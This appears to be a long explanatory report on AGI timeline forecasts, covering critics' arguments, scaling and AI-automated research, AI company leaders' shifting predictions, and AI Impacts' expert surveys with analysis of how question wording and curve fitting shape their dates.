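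Marcus has mostly argued against other people's early dates, but in 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2029. Marcus said he would lose if AI could do three of five things: understand films, understand novels, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, turn written proofs into a form that computers can check, and work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Musk didn't accept. If he had, Marcus would now be in some danger of losing, even if AI could not pass the cooking test.

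### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan on open-ended work and institutions

Kapoor and Narayanan, of Princeton University, first argued that AI is a "normal" technology in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They put electricity and the internet in the same category, so "normal" did not mean unimportant. With Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, they have since presented a version of the argument that rates AI more highly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organizational change will affect the pace of social change more than capability will.

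They give medicine as an example. AI may well find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to show that a drug is safe. They want governments to ask whether trials could be quicker, rather than assume that superintelligence will remove the obstacle or that nothing can. This argument is about when AI will change the economy, and is compatible with the capability itself arriving very early.

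They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones, which does bear on capability. Their main evidence is an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. The researchers gave an AI agent the central questions of two AI papers that were written but not yet public. For each question, the agent had six days, computing power for experiments and $3,000 of model use. The original authors then marked the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

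The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and firmly rejected both. The agents proposed sensible hypotheses, similar to the researchers' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing course. They finished with more than half the budget for model use unspent, although one agent could have paid for a better experiment.

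Two papers are a very small sample. The judges may also have been biased, because they knew they were reading an AI's work and had already answered the same questions in their own way. The agents used Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with a second run on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and both companies have since released stronger models. Still, the failures look like poor judgement about research, which is hard to attribute to biased judges.

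It is less clear that the gap is growing. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours also found AI much worse at messy work. An AI managing a real café in Stockholm ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. But models had improved at such work too, from "catastrophic failure to mere failure", and no existing test could show whether they were improving faster at clean tasks or at messy ones.

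### The reply from scaling

The best evidence against all these critics is that AI has often gained abilities that people said would require new ideas. In 2025 many commentators thought AI agents would not be useful until somebody solved continual learning, built world models or found a better architecture. At the end of that year, agents became useful to tens of thousands of programmers, with no visible progress on any of these problems. 80,000 Hours knew of no better explanation than that more data, computing power and reinforcement learning had worked again.

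Wiblin (2026) explains in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that companies have scaled several methods in turn. They first spent more computing power on training models to predict the next word. When the returns began to fall, they turned to training from human ratings, which made the models helpful assistants. Next they trained models to reason about problems with checkable answers, and gave them longer to think. Each method had diminishing returns, but progress continued because there was always another method to scale.

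This record makes it unwise to infer a plateau in AI from a plateau in one method. But it doesn't guarantee that another method will follow, and the latest methods have been less general than developers hoped. In 2025 many developers expected that training models on mathematics and code would make them better at everything. The models improved at both, but they did not suddenly become able to book a flight or organise an event. Wiblin thought that if agents did learn such tasks, it would be because companies had trained them specifically to do them.

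Patel made a sharper version of this point in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Companies were paying for simulated workplaces in which AI models practised using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argued that if a machine that learned like a person were close, there would be no point teaching it these skills beforehand, because it could pick them up at work. Patel therefore took the spending as a sign that such a machine was not close, whatever the companies' leaders said in public. But a company might pay for this training just to have something to sell in the meantime, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

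Rapid scaling also has a time limit. AI companies have scaled quickly by taking chips, electricity and engineers from the rest of the economy. Wiblin expects that at present rates AI will be using a large share of all three by 2032, after which growth would have to wait for new factories. If scaling produces AGI without a new idea, it will probably do so before then or much more slowly afterwards.

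### Whether AI can find the missing ideas

Even if the critics are right that AI needs new ideas, AI itself may find them. The argument for this is that AI research resembles the mathematics at which AI now excels. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI is good at solving well-defined problems by combining known ideas from different fields and persisting for a very long time. A machine that tries thousands of combinations until one works would be more valuable to AI companies than to mathematicians, because the companies mainly want to know whether a change makes a model better, while mathematicians also want to understand why a result is true.

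His example is the transformer, the neural network design behind present language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Other researchers already knew that its central mechanism, called attention, was useful. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, a fast and well-read searcher might have found one of the most important ideas in modern AI.

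One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, replied that somebody has to choose the measure before a machine can improve its score, and that turning a vague goal such as intelligence into a measure is most of the work. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. The video game test fairly measures the quick learning that present models lack. It would show researchers whether a new idea worked, but they would still have to decide which idea to try.

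The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues is direct evidence against the optimistic view, since agents that can't abandon a bad approach are unlikely to invent a good one. Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models, is also doubtful. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he accepts that models will be superhuman at engineering large computer systems within a few years. This will make experiments much easier to run, but he doesn't expect it to make the models "dramatically different in nature". He suspects that researchers at AI companies have seen the engineering speed up and assumed that the rest of their job will too.

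### Hassabis and Patel

Some experts who think important ideas are missing still don't forecast a late date. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind listed reasoning, long-term memory and hierarchical planning (planning at several levels of detail) as missing abilities, which overlaps heavily with Russell's list. He said that models were strong in some areas and surprisingly weak in others. He also wanted a system that could invent its own scientific hypotheses as well as prove existing ones. A program could play Go better than any person, but he asked whether one could invent Go, or arrive at relativity with what Einstein knew.

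In the same interview, Hassabis said AGI was probably three to five years away. Russell's similar list had led him to guess about eighty years. Critics doubt that the problems on Hassabis's list can be solved that soon, because researchers have worked on some of them for decades. His forecast makes sense only if he expects a large company with plenty of computing power to solve them much faster than researchers have so far. Reasoning, at least, has improved enormously since Hassabis made his list.

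Patel now expects superintelligence sooner, though he has kept most of his diagnosis of what AI lacks. In June 2025, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, he called the inability to learn on the job a "huge huge problem" and did not expect a solution within a few years. Early in 2026 he would still have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. In November he wrote that he expected it by 2030 and that it could plausibly come as early as 2027.

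Nobody had solved continual learning in between, and Patel still says that GPT-6 can't do his video editor's work. But he changed his estimate of how quickly AI companies would find what was missing. In about two years, AI had gone from struggling with school mathematics competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem, and Patel came to think that its ability to do AI research would improve in the same way. He now expects AI to match the best human researchers within a couple of years at most, and perhaps within months. AI would then progress as much in one year as it did between GPT-3, released in 2020, and GPT-6. Models that can't learn on the job might therefore help to solve continual learning.

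### The rate of discovery

Much of the dispute therefore comes down to how often breakthroughs happen. As an illustration, suppose AGI needs three more breakthroughs, and that they arrive at random at a steady average rate. The chance that fewer than three have arrived after *t* years, at a rate of *r* a year, is

e^(−rt) × (1 + rt + (rt)²/2)

This falls to 50% when *rt* is about 2.67, so the median wait is 2.67 divided by the rate. The table gives the results for several invented rates.

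| Average rate of breakthroughs | Median wait for three | Chance of all three within four years |
|---|---|---|
| One every five years | 13.4 years | 5% |
| One every two years | 5.3 years | 32% |
| One a year | 2.7 years | 76% |
| One every five years at first, then one a year after three years | 5.1 years | 22% |

Two people can agree that exactly three ideas are missing and still give median forecasts more than ten years apart. The last row is close to Patel's position that people will find ideas slowly until AI takes over the search. Disagreement about the number of ideas matters less here. At one breakthrough every five years, needing two ideas instead of three shortens the median wait from about 13 years to a little over eight.

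The historical rate of breakthroughs depends on what counts as one. If each of the training methods on Wiblin's list counts, there has been about one every two years since 2020. Sutton would say that none of them addressed the main problem, which has been open for forty years. By his count, the past rate gives little reason to expect a solution soon unless the search itself has changed. Patel thinks AI has changed the search, while Lambert thinks AI has changed only the engineering.

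When someone is unsure which rate is right, a moderate change in their view can change the median wait a lot. With a 20% chance that the rate is one a year and an 80% chance that it is one every five years, the median wait is about 11 years. If the chance of the faster rate rises to 60%, the median falls to just over four years.

Something similar happened when Patel brought together Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, in November 2026. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. But Erdil gave about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. According to Patel, both agreed this was not a huge difference.

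## What the leaders of AI companies have predicted

Most leaders of the largest AI companies think that transformative AI needs few new ideas, or that those ideas will come quickly. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, have all forecast that AI will match or surpass people before 2030. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, has said for more than a decade that there is a 50% chance of this by 2028. These leaders often give their forecasts in years from the day they are speaking, which makes them hard to compare, so the table converts them into calendar years.

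| Speaker | Date said | What was forecast | Year given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | October 2024 | "Powerful AI" | Possibly 2026, possibly much later |
| Amodei | January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything | Most likely 2026–2027 |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Amodei | February 2026 | A "country of geniuses" in a data center | About even odds on 2027–2029; about 90% by 2036 |
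| Altman | January 2025 | AGI, "probably" | By January 2029 |
| Altman | October 2025 | Automated AI research intern (a goal) | September 2026 |
| Altman | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher (a goal) | March 2028 |
| Brockman, OpenAI | September 2026 | AGI | Already here |
| Altman | December 2026 | The singularity | "On the eve"; no year |
| Hassabis | May 2023 | Human-level AI | Within a few years, perhaps a decade |
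| Hassabis | January 2025 | AGI, "probably" | 2028–2030 |
| Hassabis | Mid-2025 | AGI, "maybe 50% chance" | 2030–2035 |
| Hassabis | June 2026 | AGI | 2029–2031 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Legg | June 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| Legg | December 2025 | "Minimal AGI" | 50% by 2028 |
| Musk | July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than people | By 2025 |
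| Musk | Spring 2024 | AI smarter than any one person | 2025, or 2026 at the latest |
| Musk | January 2026 | AI smarter than any one person | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |

### Amodei and Anthropic

Amodei dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI", which he defined in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do anything a person can do remotely with a computer, and could work alone for days or weeks on one task. Its owner could run millions of copies, each perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He wrote that powerful AI might come as early as 2026 but could take much longer.

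Amodei soon sounded more certain. In a January 2025 essay on the Chinese company DeepSeek and American export controls, he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. In March, Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. The company cited *Machines of Loving Grace* as the source, although that essay had called 2026 only a possibility.

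Amodei has since moved his dates back somewhat. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. The next month he told Patel that he was about 90% sure of a country of geniuses within ten years, and that he had a hunch, closer to 50-50, that it would take one to three. If he gave roughly even odds of arrival by early 2029, his odds for early 2027 must have been much lower, so he was less confident in February 2026 than his company had been a year earlier.

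Amodei's November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed slowing development by waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The proposal suggests that he did not think such models were far away. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis fits the mathematical part of his definition of powerful AI, but nobody has shown the same ability across most other fields.

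### Altman and OpenAI

Sam Altman first predicted that AGI would arrive in 2025, ten years after OpenAI's founding. In January 2025 he said this date had been "totally random", according to a Bloomberg column republished by NDTV. In the same interview he predicted that AGI would probably arrive "during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. He also said that AGI had become "a very sloppy term", as Time reported. His rough test was whether AI could do the work of very skilled people in important jobs.

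In December 2024, Sam Altman said that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". On the day Bloomberg published its interview with him, he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI. Two weeks later, rumours spread online that OpenAI had already built AGI in secret, and Altman told his followers to lower their expectations (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*). These statements don't strictly contradict one another. But if AGI can arrive without changing much, its arrival date is less useful to anyone who wants to know when AI will transform the economy.

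In October 2025 Altman announced two more specific goals for OpenAI in a post that *automated research* (Kellogg, 2025) reproduced. OpenAI wanted "an automated AI research intern" by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips used to train and run AI models), and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman added, "We may totally fail at this goal."

OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had met the first goal. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman repeated the claim to developers three weeks later (Constantin, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, 2026).

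Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result. The definition also depends heavily on the words "under human direction". By OpenAI's figures, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They were good at checking on training runs but failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

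Human interns also need supervision, so calling the system an intern is defensible. OpenAI met the goal as it defined it, but a reader in 2025 could easily have expected a system that needed less help. The 2028 goal will be harder to judge because OpenAI describes the automated researcher as a system that can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision, but sets no minimum length or difficulty for its tasks.

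Three days before the intern announcement, Brockman said he thought AGI was here, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with every human cognitive ability. Such a system could do AI research as well as a human researcher, and OpenAI does not expect to have one that can until 2028. If that timeline is realistic, Brockman can't be right under Hassabis's definition.

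Altman has become less confident about how quickly AI will change the economy. In August 2026 he said that when GPT-4 came out in 2023, he expected it to disrupt the software industry quickly, but companies and people change their habits more slowly than he had thought, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026). He gave himself as an example, saying he still copied and pasted text and kept to-do lists by hand even though OpenAI's Codex agent could do this for him.

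In a podcast released on December 6, Sam Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He gave no date for the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI advances too quickly for people to understand or control. When asked, in effect, how soon much smarter models would deliver inventions such as nanobots or a space elevator, he said it was hard to have a strong intuition.

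### Hassabis and Legg

Hassabis has changed his forecast more often than the others. In May 2023 he said human-level AI could be "just a few years" away, perhaps within a decade (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*). In January 2025 his estimate was three to five years. That month he also ruled out any company reaching AGI in 2025 and criticised people who hyped the technology for business reasons (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*).

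He was more cautious later that year. In WIRED's The Big Interview, he gave a "maybe 50% chance" of AGI in the next five to ten years, and he was still using that range in August. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade.

Hassabis's forecasts then moved nearer. In April 2026 he thought AGI was very likely within five years and called computing power the biggest bottleneck, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In May he said four years or even sooner, which Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) attributed to his growing confidence in the industry's technical approach. In June he gave a range of three to five years, give or take one. By October his range was two to three years, and he said "I'm updating nearer and nearer," as quoted by Hunt (2026) in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*.

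His estimate has shortened partly because time has passed. Three to five years from January 2025 meant early 2028 to early 2030. Two to three years from October 2026 means late 2028 to late 2029, which falls entirely within the earlier range. But in June 2026 his range was mid-2029 to mid-2031, so his latest forecast is about a year earlier than that one.

Hassabis has been aiming at roughly 2030 since he founded DeepMind in 2010 with what he described as a 20-year mission. In The Big Interview, he said it was "pretty much dead on track". He said at Stanford, in an interview published by McDowell (2026), that the "broad arcs" of the plan had gone "unbelievably well". The founders may have made a very good estimate in 2010, or the date he chose as an entrepreneur may still influence what seems plausible to him.

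It is not clear why Hassabis changed his mind between June and October, and Hunt also considers the question open. 澎湃新闻 links the new date partly to Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company he also runs, which raised $2.1 billion in May. But Isomorphic had not yet begun its first human trial, and designing good drugs would be weak evidence that AI has every ability of the human mind. According to Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, Hassabis had said in an earlier interview that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". He has not announced a solution.

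Legg has hardly changed his date. In a June 2011 Q&A on the forum LessWrong, he gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050. In December 2025 he wrote that since 2009 he had consistently predicted a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

But an unchanged number can hide a large change in opinion. Suppose that in 2011 his probability rose evenly from 10% at the end of 2018 to 50% at the end of 2028. It would then have reached 38% by the end of 2025. Since AGI had not arrived by that time, in his view, those 38 points were gone, and the chance of it arriving in the remaining three years should have been

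(50 − 38) ÷ (100 − 38) ≈ 19%

Legg still said 50%, so what he had learned since 2011 must have raised his estimate a great deal. His definition may explain some of the rise. His 2025 forecast is for "minimal AGI", a system that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do, and he expects AI that matches exceptional people to take longer.

### Musk

Musk's dates have slipped the most. In July 2020 he told the *New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In March 2024 he wrote that it would probably be smarter than any single human "next year", and a few weeks later he extended this to two years. In January 2026 he expected this by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. By then his 2020 forecast had expired, and his March 2024 date had moved later by at least a year.

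His longer forecasts have been steadier. In 2022 he posted that he would be surprised if there were no AGI by 2029, which led Marcus to offer his bet. In 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than all humans combined by 2029, but he has since moved that date to 2030 or 2031. He rarely gives probabilities, but in October 2025 he put the chance that xAI's planned Grok 5 model would achieve AGI at 10%. "Smarter than any human" is also hard to apply as a standard because he does not specify the tasks. A chess program was better than any human at chess in the 1990s, but no model is yet better than every person at everything.

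### AI that does AI research

The leaders give two main reasons for expecting transformative AI this soon. The simpler one is that current trends will continue. In November 2024 Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that anyone who judged by eye how quickly capabilities were increasing would conclude that AI would reach that point by 2026 or 2027. Legg reasoned similarly long before language models. He expected exponential growth in computing power and data to let researchers train systems in the 2020s on more data than a person takes in during a lifetime.

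The more important reason is that AI may speed up its own development. The Information has called an automated AI researcher the "holy grail" for companies such as OpenAI. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one to two years away from building its next generation by itself. According to Fried, other models helped OpenAI supervise the training of GPT-6 Astra, the first time they had played a significant part.

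A simple model shows why this matters so much to the dates. Suppose developers take 12 months to build a new generation of models, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast. The next generation will take 8 months, the one after that a little over 5, and so on. However many generations follow, the total time never exceeds

12 + 8 + 5.3 + … = 12 ÷ (1 − 2/3) = 36 months

Real development would run into a shortage of chips or electricity long before this, but even the first few steps would bring AGI much closer. Wiblin says these steps might not happen because researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work. If every generation also needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the extra work cancels out the speedup, and each generation still takes 12 months. An AI company could then have AI write nearly all its code without progressing any faster.

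The overall speedup also depends on how much of the research AI can accelerate. Suppose writing code and running experiments take 60 of every 100 hours of a researcher's work, and agents do both ten times as fast. The same work then takes 46 hours, so research goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the agents did their part instantly, the other 40 hours would remain, and research would go only 2.5 times as fast. Anyone who expects AI to speed up research tenfold has to believe that it will soon take over most of those 40 hours too.

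OpenAI's figures show rapid growth in the research work its agents carry out, but little in their role in planning it. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organization were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labor, up from less than one in the spring. The number of experiments per researcher running them had also reached a record, partly because the company had more computing power. But high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI does not expect overall progress to keep pace with these measures.

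Amodei and Hassabis discussed this difference at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Amodei expected models that were good at programming and AI research to build the next generation of models, which would speed up progress. Hassabis agreed that programming and mathematics would be easier to automate because a machine can check the answers. But he thought natural science would take longer, since someone has to run experiments, and he doubted that AI could yet come up with the right questions. This was much of the reason his date was later than Amodei's at the time.

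### Points, goals and probabilities

Most of these statements are less informative than the forecasts in a good survey. Only Legg's 2011 answer gives several probabilities for different years. Hassabis and Amodei have given a few probabilities, and Altman has mostly used words such as "probably", which one listener may take to mean 55% and another 90%. When a forecast has no probability, a missed date is weak evidence that the speaker's judgement was bad. If Musk had said in 2024 that AI had a 30% chance of being smarter than anyone by the end of 2025, it would be no surprise that this did not happen.

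OpenAI's two research targets reflect what the company hopes to achieve as well as what it expects. A manager may choose a date that the staff have only a one-in-three chance of meeting, because it makes them work faster. Altman's warning that OpenAI might "totally fail" suggests he knew the difference between a target and a prediction, but news reports often treat the March 2028 target as a prediction.

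The audience also affects what a speaker emphasises. Anthropic gave its date in a document asking the American government for tighter controls on chip exports and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. Both requests would have been less urgent if powerful AI were due in 2040. But a company that sincerely believed the earlier date would have made the same requests, so they do not show that the date was insincere.

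Vague definitions cause even more trouble. Altman's forecast for the presidential term came true more than two years early by Brockman's definition of AGI, but is still open by Hassabis's. Anthropic's list of abilities is more specific. Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test", which Kanchwala describes as a way to assess AGI. It builds on Hassabis's question of whether a system could arrive at relativity with what Einstein knew. Other researchers could try the test if they could keep later physics out of the training data, but passing it would show only one of the many abilities Hassabis requires.

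The leaders also disagree with one another more than their reputation suggests. In autumn 2026 Brockman thought AGI had arrived, while Hassabis thought it was two to three years away. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel that AI able to learn as well as a person, and then become superhuman, was five to 20 years away, or between 2030 and 2045. Sutskever had helped start the industry's enthusiasm for scaling, but he now thought scaling was no longer enough and the field had returned to an "age of research". The later half of his range overlaps with many academic forecasts.

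## What surveys of AI researchers have found

In surveys, published AI researchers have given much later dates for transformative AI than most company leaders give. The main series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its questions have hardly changed, so the results show how opinion has moved. The dates are less reliable than they look, because the wording of a question can shift them by decades.

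### Surveys before ChatGPT

Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and 170 people, about 31%, replied. In each group, the median estimate of when machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do most human professions was between 2040 and 2050. Across all respondents, the median date for a 90% chance was 2075.

People who had attended AGI conferences gave a median of 2040, while the 29 who replied from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors gave 2050. The conference attendees presumably thought AGI was worth working on, so they may not be typical of the field.

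AI Impacts tried to avoid this problem by writing to everyone who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. It did this in 2016 and 2022, then added four more venues in 2023. Another team surveyed similar researchers in 2019 but changed the definition of HLMI, so AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns against comparing much of the 2019 data with the rest of the series.

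| Survey | Population | Replies | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Four groups of experts | 170 (31%) | 2040–2050, on an easier definition | No question |
| ESPAI 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2136 |
| ESPAI 2022 | Authors at two conferences | 738 (about 17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| ESPAI 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |

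Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' forecast date for HLMI (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people) moved by only one year, while their date for FAOL (machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply) moved later by 28 years. If researchers had become more or less hopeful about AI in general, the two dates should have moved in the same direction.

### The 2023 survey

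AI Impacts ran the third survey in October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT. The HLMI date was 13 years earlier than in the survey 14 months before, and the FAOL date was 48 years earlier. The date by which researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance moved less, from 2029 to 2027.

The timing suggests that ChatGPT and the other advances of that year changed researchers' minds, although nobody asked them why their forecasts had shifted. Adding four venues to the survey doesn't explain the shift, because researchers from those venues held similar opinions to researchers from the original two. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because Grace and colleagues found that, among respondents who received the HLMI question in one of its two formats, a difference that large would occur about once in 10,000 times if opinion had not changed.

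Researchers changed their forecasts for particular tasks much less. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel, and asked when each would be feasible, meaning one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Respondents gave all but six at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. For the 32 tasks that were also in the 2022 survey, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, though for 11 it moved later. Part of the reason for the small change is that a task already expected in six or seven years can't move 13 years closer. But researchers had also become much more optimistic about the distant goal than about the individual tasks.

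Of the 18 tasks in the first survey, 15 had later forecast dates in 2023 than in 2016, even though the forecast for HLMI had moved earlier.

AI Impacts also estimated a date indirectly, by asking researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If someone had worked in computer vision for ten years and thought the field had covered a third of the distance in that time, the remaining two thirds would take another 20 years at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, or about 2042, which is fairly close to the date that researchers gave for HLMI directly.

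This method assumes that progress continues at a constant speed, but 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and only 17% said it had been faster in the first half. If the acceleration continued, human-level performance would come sooner than projected. But each projection covers only one area, and a machine that has to do everything could arrive later because it depends on progress in the slowest area.

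The 2023 survey included a question about a version of company leaders' argument that AI will speed up its own development. It described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct, but gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, rising to 60% within 30 years. These questions assumed that HLMI already existed. Amodei and others expect AI to speed up research before that point, which would bring HLMI closer, and the survey had no question about this.

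### How three answers become one date

2047 is the year in which the average of the curves fitted to each respondent's answers reaches 50%. Each curve is a gamma distribution, a flexible shape that starts at zero and rises towards 100%.

Two invented respondents show how far the result can be from the typical answer.

| Respondent | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
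| Ana | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Ben | 20 years | 80 years | 200 years |

Their individual medians are 10 and 80 years, and halfway between them is 45 years. But after 20 years Ana's probability is 90% and Ben's is 10%, so the average is already

(90% + 10%) ÷ 2 = 50%

The pooled median is 20 years, less than half the midpoint, because Ana assigns so much probability to an early date that Ben has to add very little for the average to reach 50%. The pooled median therefore depends on the spread of each person's answers as well as their median.

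Another problem is that the pooled date for FAOL depends partly on the shape of the curve. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, but the pooled date was 93 years ahead. These respondents had usually said nothing about any year that distant, so their contribution to the average at that point comes from the curve's shape.

Suppose a respondent gives full automation a 4% chance within 10 years, 9% within 20 and 20% within 50. A curve with the same small chance every year fits these answers almost perfectly and reaches 50% after about 155 years. But a curve that levels off at 40%, and so never reaches 50%, also fits them to within about one percentage point. The respondent may believe either, or may have no opinion about the 22nd century. A gamma distribution can't level off below 100%, so fitting one always gives a date for 50%, even for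 someone who thinks full automation will probably never happen.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the ESPAI data and separated two steps that each require the analyst's judgement, fitting the curves and combining them. AI Impacts now lists the reanalysis alongside the original 2023 paper, and its open-source code lets others test how different choices change the dates. The dates 2047 and 2116 therefore depend on the analyst's choices as well as the researchers' opinions, and neither is necessarily the date a typical researcher would give.

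The narrow band that AI Impacts draws around the pooled forecast shows how precisely the survey measures the average opinion of the people who answer such surveys. It does not show how accurate that opinion is, and a survey of a million people would have a very narrow band even if they were all guessing. The band became narrower in 2023 because the sample was almost four times as large, although individual researchers disagreed as widely as ever.

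### What the wording does

AI Impacts asks about dates in two formats and assigns respondents to them at random. Half give the chance that something will happen within a fixed number of years, and the other half give the number of years until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. A person with settled beliefs would give consistent answers in either format. Anyone who thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 17 years must give it at least an even chance of arriving within 20.

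In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years estimated an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 17 years, or by about 2040. Those who were given years and asked for probabilities put the even chance at 34 years, or about 2057. AI Impacts had found the same pattern in its 2016 and 2022 surveys. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers, so using only one question format would have changed it.

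The gap between HLMI and FAOL is larger still, at 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned 1,714 people to the HLMI question and another 774 to the FAOL question, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the gap.

Full automation of labor (FAOL) should logically arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so both the order of the forecast dates and the gap between them are strange. FAOL's definition is also slightly easier to satisfy, because it requires only that the machines "could be built".

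Another possible cause is that the FAOL question came after an instruction to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and predict when that would happen. Someone who has just predicted that midwifery, for example, will be automated in the 22nd century can hardly give an earlier date for all occupations. The HLMI question also covers everything a midwife does, but it doesn't prompt respondents to think of midwifery. People may think of the occupation that is hardest to automate when they hear "every occupation", but of progress in general when they hear "every task".

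Grace and colleagues call the gap a framing effect only if the two questions refer to the same event, and they leave open whether respondents saw them that way. Some of the gap may reflect a real difference in belief, since only the HLMI question ruled out a major disruption to science. But respondents would have to think such a disruption very likely for it to add seven decades to their forecasts, so most of the gap seems to come from how the questions were framed.

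The best explanation is that many respondents did not have a date in mind before the survey. They spent about 15 minutes on it, and only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. A researcher can be an expert in training neural networks without having an opinion about when machines will be able to do every job. When AI Impacts asks for one, the researcher has to make it up, and the question affects what comes to mind.

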